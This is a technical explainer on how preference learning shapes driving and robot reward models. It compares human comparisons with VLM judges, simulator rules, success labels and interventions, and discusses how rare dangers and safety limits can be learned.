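The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with the infraction score. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the five training runs, the 50-point gain in sudden braking is 2.6 standard errors and the 4-point gain in the left turn is 0.3. So the human answers probably helped with sudden braking, but there is no good evidence that they helped with the left turn.

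The infraction score starts at 1, and each collision multiplies it by 0.6. Route completion is measured up to the first collision, so a route probably scores either 1 or 0.6. If so, an average of 0.80 means that the car crashed on half of the sudden-braking routes, even with the human answers. On the left-turn routes, the same calculation gives a crash rate of about 73% with the answers and 80% without them.

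These situations are deliberately hard, and the policy is small by current standards. Zhuang and colleagues also used the comparisons only as a baseline for their own method, which learns from brain recordings, so they may have put less work into tuning the baseline. Still, the car crashed very often even after training with 2,000 human answers and an explicit penalty for collisions. The experiment doesn't show whether the main limit was the number of answers, the reward model or the driving policy.

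### The counts side by side

Experiments generally need more answers when there are more things to learn, but the tests differ too much for a single formula to fit these results.

| Study | What the answers had to determine | Comparisons | Who answered | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and colleagues | Which trained driving style fits | About 8 | 22 people | Speed within 8% of preference on average |
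| Basu and colleagues | 7 driving weights | 20 per person, with reasons | 10 people | Preferred to the reward from plain comparisons 74% of the time |
| Bıyık and Sadigh, driving | 4 weights | 70 per person | 10 people | Researchers judged the steering sensible |
| Bıyık and Sadigh, tossing | 4 weights | 100 per person | 10 people | Researchers judged the throws reasonable |
| Biyik and colleagues | 3 to 6 weights | 60 to 90 | A program | Match with the true weights |
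| Christiano and colleagues, robots | A neural reward from the robot's state | 700 per task | People | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | A neural reward from images | 5,500 per game | People | Usually below training on the game's score |
| Zhuang and colleagues | A neural addition to a written driving reward | 2,000 | 3 people | Driving scores of 66 and 49 out of 100 |

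The tests also change down the table, from whether people like the driving to whether the policy performs a task. Comparing the 70 answers for steering with the 2,000 for braking therefore doesn't show how many answers each feature needs. Even with only four features, a car that had to avoid sudden hazards might have needed far more than 70.

None of the driving studies in the table plots performance against the number of human answers. Bıyık and Sadigh published a video of the car's driving after different numbers of questions, which shows the change but doesn't measure it. The learning curves in Basu and colleagues' paper and in the 2024 batch study come from simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues compared 350, 700 and 1,400 answers on their robot tasks and found that performance generally improved with more, but those answers also came from a program. They tested only one number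 of human answers per task. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, and were better on one task, so a curve from simulated answers can't be assumed to hold for human ones.

Someone could fill in part of the missing curve without new labels by retraining Zhuang and colleagues' reward model on 250, 500 and 1,000 of the answers and comparing the resulting cars. This would mainly take computing time. With a standard deviation of 39 points between training runs, detecting a 10-point difference at two standard errors takes about 120 runs at each size, compared with the five that Zhuang and colleagues did.

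## What can stand in for human comparisons?

Zhuang and colleagues' raters took about 10 hours to make 2,000 comparisons. A computer can produce millions if a person doesn't have to decide which trajectory is better. As substitutes for that decision, engineers have tried vision-language models, written rules applied in a simulator, the success or failure of a task, and human behaviour not intended as a comparison, such as taking over the steering wheel. These substitutes draw on different information, so they make different mistakes.

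### A vision-language model as the judge

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model like the one Poutine started from, to choose training pairs for a separate driving model:

1. The driving model, which has learned to imitate recorded driving, proposes 12 trajectories for the next five seconds.
2. A program draws each trajectory on its own top-down map, with the road and the other vehicles.
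3. Gemini receives the 12 maps, front camera views from the last four seconds, the car's speed and the route instruction.
4. The prompt makes Gemini describe the scene, the important objects, their likely movements and the risks. It then picks one trajectory by its number.
5. The program pairs the chosen trajectory with each of the other 11 and trains the driving model on the pairs with DPO.

Choosing one trajectory out of 12 gives at most $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits of information, however many pairs the program makes from that choice. All 11 pairs have the same winner, so they don't show which of the losing trajectories is worst. DPO treats a trajectory that is almost as good as the winner as a loser, just as it does one that hits a pedestrian.

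Xu and colleagues measured the results with Waymo's rater feedback score (RFS) and with the average distance from the trajectory that people rated highest:

| Training after imitation of recorded driving | RFS | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's pairs | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitating the trajectories people rated highest | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| The same, plus pairs from human ratings | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
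| The same, plus Gemini's pairs instead | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

The full method, in the last row, raised RFS by 11.9% over the pretrained model and by 4.1% over the model tuned on highly rated trajectories. It reduced the distance by 10.0% and 6.5%, respectively. (The 10.0% uses a starting distance of 3.20 metres from another table in the paper.) But of the 0.87-point gain in RFS, 0.55 came from imitating trajectories that people had rated. Without any human ratings, Gemini's pairs added only 0.15 points, and the car's plans moved 22% further from the ones people liked best.

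The paper doesn't state which scenes supplied the human labels for training. It describes the ratings used for testing as held out, but the only public ratings cover the 479 validation scenes. Either the team, most of whom work at Waymo, had unpublished ratings for the 2,037 training scenes, or they split the 479 validation scenes between training and testing. If they used all 2,037 training scenes, the method relied on more than four times as many human-labelled scenes as Poutine.

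The paper also doesn't report how often Gemini chose the trajectory that people would have chosen. The nearest evidence is the RFS of its choices, which was 7.30, compared with 7.23 for the trajectory the driving model ranked most likely and an average of 7.08 for picking one of the 12 trajectories at random. If the scores come from 479 scenes, with a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.8 between the two methods, Gemini's lead over the driving model is only 1.2 standard errors. Its choices were also 7.8% closer to the top-rated trajectories, which is better evidence that Gemini helps.

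Despite this, the final model did better on RFS with Gemini's pairs than with human ones, though worse on distance. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns more from 11 consistent pairs per scene than from three noisy ones. Another possible reason for the better RFS is that Gemini compared the driving model's own plans, whereas Waymo's raters had scored trajectories from a different model. Separating the two explanations would require people to choose from the same 12 trajectories as Gemini.

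A vision-language model can use information that is hard to put in a formula. In one scene from the paper, Gemini's output mentioned that cones narrowed the lane and that construction workers might be nearby. But the model has to predict what everyone will do next, while Waymo's raters could watch what happened. It also has to judge from pictures whether two vehicles will touch. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on judging collisions, without extra training. The best was right 64% of the time, and two were right only about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro may well do better, but a team that uses it to choose safe trajectories should first measure how accurately it judges collisions.

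### Rules applied in a simulator

A simulator has exact positions, so it can detect a collision without interpreting a picture. NAVSIM, the benchmark on which NoRD was tested, runs each plan against recorded traffic and combines five results into a score out of 100:

$$\text{PDMS} = 100 \times \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC checks the time to a possible collision, and C is comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that causes a crash or leaves the road scores zero, however fast and smooth it is.

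In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these scores into preference pairs. Their policy assigns a probability to each of 8,192 standard trajectories, made by clustering human drives. They first trained it to favour trajectories that were close to the recorded human drive and scored highly under the rules. Then they sampled 1,024 trajectories per scene from the policy and took the one with the best combined score as the winner. The loser was the trajectory closest to the human drive among those with a PDMS below 30.

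The winner and loser can therefore look very similar. When overtaking, for example, a small sideways shift from the human path can cause a collision. Imitation training hardly penalises the shift because it is so small, but the pair labels the shifted path as worse. Shang and colleagues found that choosing pairs this way raised the average score from 88.8 to 90.0, while pairing the best trajectory with the worst raised it to 89.3. If each scene supplies one pair per pass, ten passes over about 103,000 scenes yield roughly a million pairs.

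The recorded human drives were still important. In the first stage of training, the policy scored 82.5 with imitation alone, 87.2 with the rules alone and 88.8 with both. The version trained only on the rules made more progress than the combined one, but scored lower on collisions (95.3 against 97.9) and time-to-collision (88.7 against 93.6). Shang and colleagues attribute this to aggressive driving when training doesn't take account of what a human would do. They also trained the method for Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, where the car completed 30.6% of 220 short routes on time and without a traffic violation. This was slightly better than the 30.0% of the strongest rival they list, but the car still failed on more than two-thirds of the routes, which is far from safe.

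Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, scored far more trajectories. A driving log shows one good way through each scene, and they create others by bending it. If $e_t$ is the recorded position at step $t$, and $r$ runs from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last, the new position is

$$x_t(u) = e_t + (6r^5 - 15r^4 + 10r^3)\,u$$

where $u$ is how far they move the endpoint. The start stays fixed and the change builds up smoothly. Moving the endpoint two metres to the left, for instance, moves the midpoint one metre to the left. Moving it forwards makes the car go faster.

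The simulator then drives each bent path against the recorded traffic and scores it. Rao and colleagues kept 3,072 scored paths per scene, including failures, for 103,263 scenes. That makes about 317 million scored paths, compared with the 1,437 trajectories that Waymo's raters scored in its published data. A person who spent five seconds on each path and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 220 years to score all 317 million.

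They selected 2.61 million trajectories from this archive as examples of good driving. Each scored at least 95 overall, with full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and direction of travel. Each also differed from the others in its scene by at least 0.25 metres on average. Adding these examples to training raised the planner's score by 0.64 points with everything else unchanged.

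With a further stage that refines the planned paths, DriveSTA scored 95.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for ChainFlow-VLA, the system it builds on. Their collision scores were equal, and DriveSTA's time-to-collision score was slightly lower, so the gain came from making more progress and staying on the road more reliably. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop test, DriveSTA had the highest average of the seven systems trained on similar amounts of data, at 44.0 out of 100, and the next highest was 39.4. But it scored lowest of the seven, at 25.3, on the 84 episodes that HUGSIM classes as extreme. Hundreds of millions of automatic labels improved typical performance more than performance in the hardest scenes.

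### Faults the rules miss

The PDMS formula has no term for how much room a car leaves. Suppose a car squeezes past a cyclist without touching them or failing the time-to-collision check. With full progress and comfort, it scores 100. A wide pass that makes only 80% as much progress scores $100 \times (4 + 5 + 2)/12 \approx 92$. Most people would choose the wide pass, but a million pairs based on this formula would teach the car to squeeze through.

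Rules with thresholds also leave many ties. In the archive of bent paths, 49% scored 100 and 34% scored zero. The formula cannot distinguish between the paths with perfect scores, but human comparisons could, because people might find some of them frightening and others pleasant.

The rules can also give cautious driving a low score. In 55% of the scenes with selected examples, at least one bent path outscored the human driver. When a human drive scored below 95, the lost points nearly always came from slow progress alone. Some of those drivers were probably just slow, but others may have slowed for a reason the formula omits, such as a child standing near the kerb.

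Recorded traffic also can't show how other road users would respond to the car. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that scoring each plan separately doesn't keep successive plans consistent. When they expanded the training data for the first stage of their system, the system's overall score on a harder test rose from 50.8 to 56.1. But its score for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3 in the parts of the test where other road users respond.

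The version of PDMS above also ignores traffic lights, solid lines and the route. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that should merge right to take a side road but carries straight on. It still gets a high score because it doesn't hit anything. To correct this, they built a dataset of about 200,000 trajectories with seven scores each. Five come from NAVSIM's rules. Another rule checks that the car followed the route by comparing the plan's final sideways position with the human driver's. A model called Qwen3.5 scores legality: 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. A program marks the planned path and any collision points on the camera image to help the model.

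They then trained a small vision-language model, with about 1 billion parameters, to predict these scores from an unmarked image. In a test on 5,000 samples, its collision predictions matched the simulator's results 81% of the time, and its legality predictions matched Qwen3.5's judgements 98% of the time. The legality figure doesn't show how often either model is right about the law, and high agreement is easier to reach because violations are uncommon in the dataset.

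Chen and colleagues used the scores as rewards for reinforcement learning and tested the resulting policies on Bench2Drive:

| Reward | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| PDMS predicted by the model | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| PDMS from the rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| PDMS from the rules, plus predicted legality and route-following | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

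The predicted score gave most of the improvement in driving score that the real rules did, which is useful where the exact positions of other vehicles are unavailable. Adding legality and route-following helped a little more, but the 2.2-point gain in success rate is only about half a standard error on 220 routes. Comfort fell by more than half in every case. The reward includes comfort, but nearly every trajectory in the dataset gets the maximum comfort score, so the policy had little to learn from.

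The trained reward model was less useful for choosing among finished plans. Chen and colleagues sampled four plans per scene from a driving model that scores 90.3 on NAVSIM. Always choosing the best of the four would score 93.0, but the reward model's choices scored 90.5. The improvement came from the progress score, which rose from 84.4 to 87.1, while the collision-avoidance score fell slightly, from 98.4 to 98.0.

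### Success and failure as labels

For many robot tasks, the outcome already shows which of two attempts was better. A robot that puts a marker in a pen holder has done better than one that drops it, and nobody needs to compare the videos. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, used this to train a reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. They built all the comparisons automatically, without any new human preference labels:

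| Source of the pair | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Two attempts at the same task | The attempt that succeeded or got further | The attempt that failed or made less progress |
| Videos of different tasks, with one instruction | The video that matches the instruction | The video of the other task |
| One successful attempt | Part of the video played forwards | The same part with some or all of it played backwards |

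The pairs with the wrong task train the model to take the instruction into account, so that a robot isn't rewarded for neatly moving the wrong object. The rewound videos look like a robot undoing its own work. Both kinds of example can be made from successful attempts alone.

The model, Robometer, also learns from progress labels. If a successful attempt lasts ten seconds, the program labels the robot's progress as 30% after three seconds and 100% at the end. This doesn't work for failed attempts, because progress may rise and fall, so earlier reward models of this kind couldn't learn from most of them. Robometer can learn from failures through comparisons, which only have to record that the failure was worse than the success. It receives eight frames from each video, whatever the video's length, so that it can't use length as a clue to quality.

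Liang and colleagues tested the reward model on 976 new trajectories from three institutions. They measured how well it ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one:

| Training | Kendall's $\tau$ | Average reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 |
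| Progress labels and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. More than two thirds of the improvement came before the training included any real failures. But the method depended on a large pretrained vision-language model. When Liang and colleagues replaced it with a smaller network trained from scratch, $\tau$ fell to 0.01, which is no better than chance.

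They then used Robometer's rewards to train a real robot arm. With up to 45 minutes of practice, its success rate on a simple task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% using rewards from RoboReward, the strongest earlier model they tested. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each figure comes from 20 trials. RoboReward often gave the full reward for picking up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake.

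A task's outcome doesn't reveal whether the robot performed it safely. If the arm passes a few centimetres from someone's face and then puts the marker in the holder, the attempt still counts as a success. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no measurements of contact force, may miss rare kinds of failure, and hasn't learned to predict safety-critical states. They suggest adding a part that learns from safety labels, which someone would have to provide. The problem is worse in driving, because almost all drives end without a crash, including drives with near misses.

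### Interventions, corrections and speech

People also reveal preferences while supervising a machine. A safety driver who takes over presumably prefers their own action to what the car was about to do. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) turns each intervention into several comparisons.

In their method, a program predicts where the car will be over the next few steps if it keeps doing the same thing, and shows the path to the supervisor. If the path leads to a crash or off the road, the supervisor takes over. Suppose the car intends to drive straight on (action $a_n$) towards a cyclist, and the supervisor steers left instead (action $a_h$). The program takes the next $L$ predicted positions on the straight path, $\tilde{s}_1, \dots, \tilde{s}_L$, and records at each one that steering left is better than going straight. It then trains the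 policy $\pi$ on

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde{s}_i) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde{s}_i)\big)$$

averaged over these comparisons, together with a loss for imitating the supervisor. This resembles DPO without the starting policy.

The extra comparisons matter because the supervisor intervenes early. The car never reaches the positions just behind the cyclist during training, so imitation alone doesn't teach it what to do there. With $L = 5$, one intervention gives five comparisons at positions the policy would have reached.

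But the labels at those places are assumptions. Steering gently left may be right 30 metres behind the cyclist, but at 5 metres the supervisor would brake hard. The comparison would still correctly rank steering above going straight, but it would not teach the car to brake. Past the cyclist, it would teach the car to move into the oncoming lane for no reason. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the supervisor. The bound depends on how well the predicted positions match those the policy visits, and on how often the assumed labels are right. A larger $L$ can improve coverage but makes wrong labels more likely. In driving and robot simulators, with humans and trained policies as supervisors, they report needing fewer demonstrations than an earlier method of learning from interventions.

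Even a correct steering correction can be ambiguous. A passenger who nudges the wheel to the left near a cyclist might want more room for the cyclist, or might dislike driving close to the kerb. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines such corrections with speech. A language model estimates which features of the reward a remark refers to, and the program uses this estimate to interpret the correction. If the passenger adds "give the bike more space", the weight on clearance from cyclists should change and the weight on distance from the kerb should not. Basu and colleagues got a similar benefit by asking people for the reason behind each comparison, but speech lets the passenger give the reason without stopping for a question.

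Self-play needs even less from people. Copies of a policy drive together in a simulator, respond to one another and learn from a written reward. A self-play study from June 2026 used only 30 minutes of human demonstrations. But the reward still has to define good driving, and its terms and weights are difficult to choose. The copies may also learn to accommodate one another in ways that human drivers wouldn't.

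### Checking the judge

Automatic labels can replace most of the human comparisons used in training, but someone still has to check whether the labels are right. A higher PDMS after training on PDMS doesn't show that they are, just as Poutine's gain on RFS couldn't rule out over-optimisation.

A basic check of a judge requires a modest number of human labels. If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time, about 680 randomly chosen comparisons are enough to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This number is the same whether the judge has labelled ten thousand pairs or 300 million. Estimating the rate separately for each of Waymo's eleven kinds of difficult scene would take about 7,500 comparisons in total. Engineers would also have to repeat the check as the policy changes, because the judge will then be scoring different trajectories.

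A high agreement rate wouldn't be enough for safety if the disagreements included the collisions. People could label the cases where the substitutes are weakest, such as paths that all score 100, or scenes where a vision-language model and the rules rank different paths first. A few thousand of these labels would probably help more than the same number spread over ordinary driving, where the rules and people mostly agree.

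Experience with language models also suggests that more data won't fix every kind of error. *WorldPM* (2025) reports on preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on about 15 million preferences from public forums. The models became steadily better at detecting answers with deceptive flaws as they and their training data grew. The largest models also improved on questions with objectively correct answers. Performance on subjective preferences showed no clear trend. If driving is similar, automatic labels may scale well for collisions and traffic law, but developers will still need to ask passengers how much room they want around a cyclist.

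## Why are rare dangers harder to learn than driving style?

Almost every minute of driving shows a car's speed, its following distance and how much room it leaves, so even a small set of comparisons holds plenty of evidence about style. The same set may contain no dangerous moments. When a comparison does include a crash, nearly everyone gives the same answer, which shows that the crash is worse but hardly shows how much worse. Without an estimate of that difference, a car can't properly weigh a small time saving against a small risk.

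### How often a random sample contains a danger

Waymo's filters kept about 0.03% of the miles they searched. If that is also the chance that a randomly chosen scene is long-tail, the chance that $n$ random scenes include at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0003)^n$$

| Random scenes | Long-tail scenes expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 2,300 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 95% |
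| 1.6 million | 480 | Practically 100% |

Random sampling would therefore take about 1.6 million scenes to match Waymo's 479 rated ones. Seeing one example isn't much use, because a scene of a cyclist losing control teaches little about furniture on the road. If Waymo's eleven categories were equally common, it would take about 110,000 random scenes to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular one, and about 200,000 for the same chance of seeing all eleven.

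Deliberate selection avoids this problem, but only for dangers that someone thought to look for. Suppose one scene in a million has a cable hanging across the road at windscreen height, and no search rule describes it. The selected set may not include one, and a random sample of 10,000 scenes would have only a 1% chance of including one.

Comparisons from a dangerous scene can teach a model about the danger only if some of the trajectories are unsafe. Raters who compare three comfortable passes of a swerving cyclist are still judging style. Waymo partly addresses this by asking labellers to include trajectories that handle the situation less well.

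### Order without size

Suppose a policy can stop safely or crash, and the true reward gap between the two outcomes is either 10 points or 20. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers the crash is $1/(1 + e^{10})$ in the first case and $1/(1 + e^{20})$ in the second. A reward-maximising policy accepts a crash risk no higher than the gain from taking the risk divided by the penalty for crashing.

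| Crash penalty | One reversed answer in about | Highest crash risk accepted for a gain of 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 485 million | 1 in 2,000 |

One car takes twice as much risk as the other, but 500 answers would almost certainly be unanimous for both. Those answers would raise the odds of the larger penalty over the smaller one by a factor of only 1.02. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 66,000 unanimous answers. If raters answer at random just 1% of the time, the random answers obscure the difference, and detecting it at two standard errors takes about 10 million answers. The probability of each answer barely changes with the penalty in this range, which is also why the reward range has such a large effect on the theoretical bounds.

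A trained reward model gives a crash a specific score even though the preference labels contain little evidence of how bad a crash is. That score depends mostly on how strongly the engineer penalises large parameters and when training stops, so two teams with identical labels could build cars that take quite different risks.

### Asking people about gambles

Raters' choices can reveal the size of the crash penalty when a crash is possible but not certain. Suppose raters compare waiting with a pass that saves time worth 1 point but has a 7% chance of a crash. With a penalty of 10 points, the pass is 0.3 points better than waiting on average, and 57% of raters should choose it. With a penalty of 20, it is 0.4 points worse, and 40% should choose it. A hundred answers give a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the two penalties.

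Such questions can also cover a huge range of penalties. A penalty of 10 million is about 20 doublings above a penalty of 10, and five perfect answers are enough to find the right doubling. Noisy raters would have to answer each question many times, but the total number of answers would still be in the hundreds.

Meaningful answers are hard to get. A close pass that ends well looks the same on video whether its risk was one in a thousand or one in a million, so the engineer would have to state the probability in words. People are generally poor at weighing such small numbers, and their answers may depend more on the wording than on the driving. The answers also depend on who bears the risk, since a passenger who accepts a gamble to save a minute may be risking a cyclist's life. Gambles could help check that a penalty isn't absurdly small, but they are a weak basis for choosing its exact value.

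### What a crowd agrees on

If people disagree about style but agree about danger, their agreement might itself identify the dangers. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, investigate this by splitting each person's reward into a personal part and a shared part:

$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action and $z$ stands for the person's goals. The shared part is $-K$ whenever the action is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Passengers may differ in whether they like speed, but each loses $K$ points if the car hits a cyclist. The program receives only the answers, not the two parts. The aim is to extract the shared part and reuse it on a new task whose written reward omits safety.

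The paper's first theorem gives a condition under which everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. If a trajectory has $L$ steps and the personal reward at each step is at most $M$ in size, two trajectories can differ by at most $2LM$ in personal reward. When $K$ is greater than $2LM$, no difference in style can make up for one unsafe action. A single reward model fitted to unlimited answers then also ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

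With 64 steps and personal rewards of up to 1, the condition requires $K$ to exceed 128. One of Lin and Brown's simulated tasks has those values, but they used $K = 10$ because larger penalties made it harder for the policy to explore. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee their experimental results, though the results are evidence that the approach can work.

The theorem also guarantees only the order. To use the fitted reward $\hat{r}$ on a new task, an engineer has to add it to the task's own reward:

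$$(1 - \omega)\, r_{\text{new}} + \omega\, \hat{r}$$

If $\omega$ is too small, the task reward outweighs the danger. Choosing $\omega$ therefore brings back the problem of choosing the crash penalty.

The second theorem concerns a crowd in which one group supplies most of the answers. A single reward model ranks trajectories by how often each would win against all the others, averaged over the crowd. If one group's share of the data is large enough, the model reproduces that group's ranking completely. A sufficient share is

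$$p > \frac{|\mathcal{T}| - 1}{N + |\mathcal{T}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of possible trajectories. To find $N$, take every pair of trajectories that the crowd disagrees about, count how many others the group ranks between them, and keep the smallest count. With 100 trajectories and $N = 10$, the threshold is 90%. If there are two groups and one supplies ten times as much data as the other, its share is 91%, so its ranking wins. The safety order survives because everyone shares it, but the reward model carries the majority's taste into every new task.

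Lin and Brown tested this tenfold imbalance in simulation. In a task called Run, a ball rolls along a corridor and must not cross the walls, which don't physically block it. The larger group wanted the ball to stand still, and the smaller one wanted it to move at a speed of 5. The learned reward scored safe trajectories above unsafe ones, as the first theorem predicts, but it scored slow trajectories too highly.

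They then added this kind of reward to new tasks. With $\omega = 0.1$, the policies earned high task rewards but broke the safety limits on many tasks. With $\omega = 0.9$, they stayed safe but did well only on tasks that resembled the majority's goal. In Run, violations were compared with those of a policy trained on the task reward alone. Averaged over ten values of $\omega$, they were 3% of that level with balanced data and 47% with unbalanced data, although the results varied widely.

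### Combining behaviours instead of rewards

To avoid choosing $\omega$, Lin and Brown's own method reuses behaviour that people approved of, instead of the reward:

1. An encoder, a small neural network, reads 16 comparisons from one person and summarises that person's taste in four numbers.
2. The program trains a low-level policy that takes the four numbers as an extra input. Each setting gives a different skill, such as moving slowly or heading left.
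3. For a new task, the skills stay fixed. A high-level policy picks a setting at each step and learns from the task reward alone.

The high-level policy can only choose among skills that already avoid violations, so it never trades a violation for task reward. Training also discourages unusual settings, because they might produce skills that nobody approved. If a trajectory uses $m$ skills in sequence, and each falls short of its best possible reward by at most $\delta$, Lin and Brown bound the expected number of violations by $m\delta/K$. With five skills, a shortfall of 1 point and $K = 10$, the bound is half a violation per trajectory.

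The proof that combining perfect skills is safe assumes that there is always a safe way to continue. This may not hold on a road, where a fast skill could hand over to a cautious one when it is too late to brake.

The averages below are across six simulated tasks. Task reward is scaled so that 1 equals the reward of a policy trained with the true safety penalty. Violations are shown as a share of those committed by a policy that ignores safety.

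| Training | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| True safety penalty known | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from mixed comparisons ($\omega = 0.5$) | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combining skills, two versions | 0.92 and 0.93 | 0.02 and 0.03 |

Combining skills removed nearly all the violations but modestly reduced task reward. However, comparisons about safety alone worked as well as knowing the true penalty, without using skills at all. When engineers can ask raters about safety separately, that is probably the better approach.

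The skills had their weakest result on the Reach task, in which six hazards appear in new places each time. The two versions committed 7% and 17% as many violations as the policy that ignored safety, compared with 4% for the policy that knew the penalty. Hazards on roads also appear in new places, so driving is more like Reach than the other five tasks, in which the danger is a wall that never moves or a fixed speed limit.

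All this took far more data than anyone has collected from people for driving. Each simulated group labelled 5,000 sets of 16 comparisons, so two groups gave 160,000 answers and four gave 320,000. A program with access to the true rewards generated all these answers.

When Lin and Brown reduced the number of sets, safety got worse while task performance fell only mildly. Safety also suffered more than task performance when they kept the total number of comparisons fixed but took fewer from each person. They explain that a small set may happen to include a comparison between two unsafe trajectories, and the encoder then treats the less unsafe one as something the person wants. In a larger set, that trajectory usually also loses to a safe one. Training the skills for less time made task performance slightly worse and left safety about the same. In these simulations, a dataset large enough for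 the task could still be too small for safety.

The approach also needs a real consensus. In Bıyık and Sadigh's study, one driver in ten preferred hitting another car to leaving the road.

### Setting the limits before learning

The main alternative is to write down the safety limits and use comparisons only for the rest. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rolling stop, which means slowing at a stop sign without quite stopping. Some people like it, but it is illegal, and a car that learned only from their comparisons would do it too.

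They write traffic rules in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time, such as "always keep at least 1 metre from the cyclist and never exceed 14 m/s". A trajectory's *robustness* is the margin by which it satisfies the rule. For this rule, it is the smaller of the two margins at the worst moment:

$$\rho = \min_t \min\big(w_1\,(\text{clearance}_t - 1),\ \ w_2\,(14 - \text{speed}_t)\big)$$

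The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are positive, and they are all that the program learns from people. Three passes of a cyclist show how they work:

| Pass | Clearance | Speed | Robustness, $w = (1, 1)$ | Robustness, $w = (1, 0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide and fast | 1.5 m | 13 m/s | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Closer and slower | 1.2 m | 10 m/s | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Too close | 0.8 m | 10 m/s | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Changing the weights reverses the order of the two legal passes, so the program can learn which style a passenger prefers. But the illegal pass has a negative margin, which stays negative when multiplied by any positive weight. It therefore ranks below both legal passes whatever the passenger says, and the program needs no comparisons to rank it there.

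Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues explain in an earlier draft, *A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles*, that no weights can satisfy a person who prefers breaking the rule. The program then fits as many of the remaining answers as it can, so a few careless or reckless answers don't weaken the rule.

In a pilot study by Karagulle and colleagues, eight people compared simulated trajectories at a stop sign and at a crossing with a pedestrian, all of which obeyed the traffic rules. The researchers' method captured people's preferences about as well as existing methods did. When the choice also included unsafe trajectories, the existing methods usually selected unsafe ones, while the researchers' method did not. The existing methods had not learned to avoid illegal trajectories because the comparisons included only legal ones.

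*Control barrier functions* apply limits while the robot moves. The engineer defines a function $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit, and allows only actions for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

So $h$ may shrink quickly when it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. For a car approaching a stopped cyclist, $h$ could be the gap minus 2 metres. The condition caps the car's speed at $\alpha h$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the car may travel at up to 10 m/s when $h$ is 20 metres, but only 2 m/s when $h$ is 4 metres. If the policy outputs a higher speed, a filter substitutes the closest permitted action.

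The choice of $\alpha$ is partly a matter of preference, because a lower value makes the car brake earlier and more gently. Cosner and co-authors combined barrier functions with preference learning on a four-legged robot, using people's comparisons to tune the balance between caution and performance. But $\alpha$ also has a physical limit, because a car that follows the speed cap exactly brakes at $\alpha$ times its speed. At 10 m/s, $\alpha = 0.5$ requires 5 m/s², which is hard braking, and $\alpha = 1$ requires 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. The engineer has to rule out values that demand too much braking before asking people what they prefer.

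Limits can also come from human feedback. Lin and Brown describe two families of methods. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers limits from demonstrations. For example, if drivers keep taking a detour that their goal doesn't explain, something on the direct route is probably off limits. This requires knowing the goal. Safe RLHF, developed for language models, asks raters about safety separately from quality and learns a cost function $C$ alongside the reward. Training then maximises reward while keeping the average cost below a limit $d$:

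$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le d$$

The engineer has to choose $d$ instead of deciding how many minutes a crash is worth. Comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so raters also have to judge individual trajectories as safe or unsafe.

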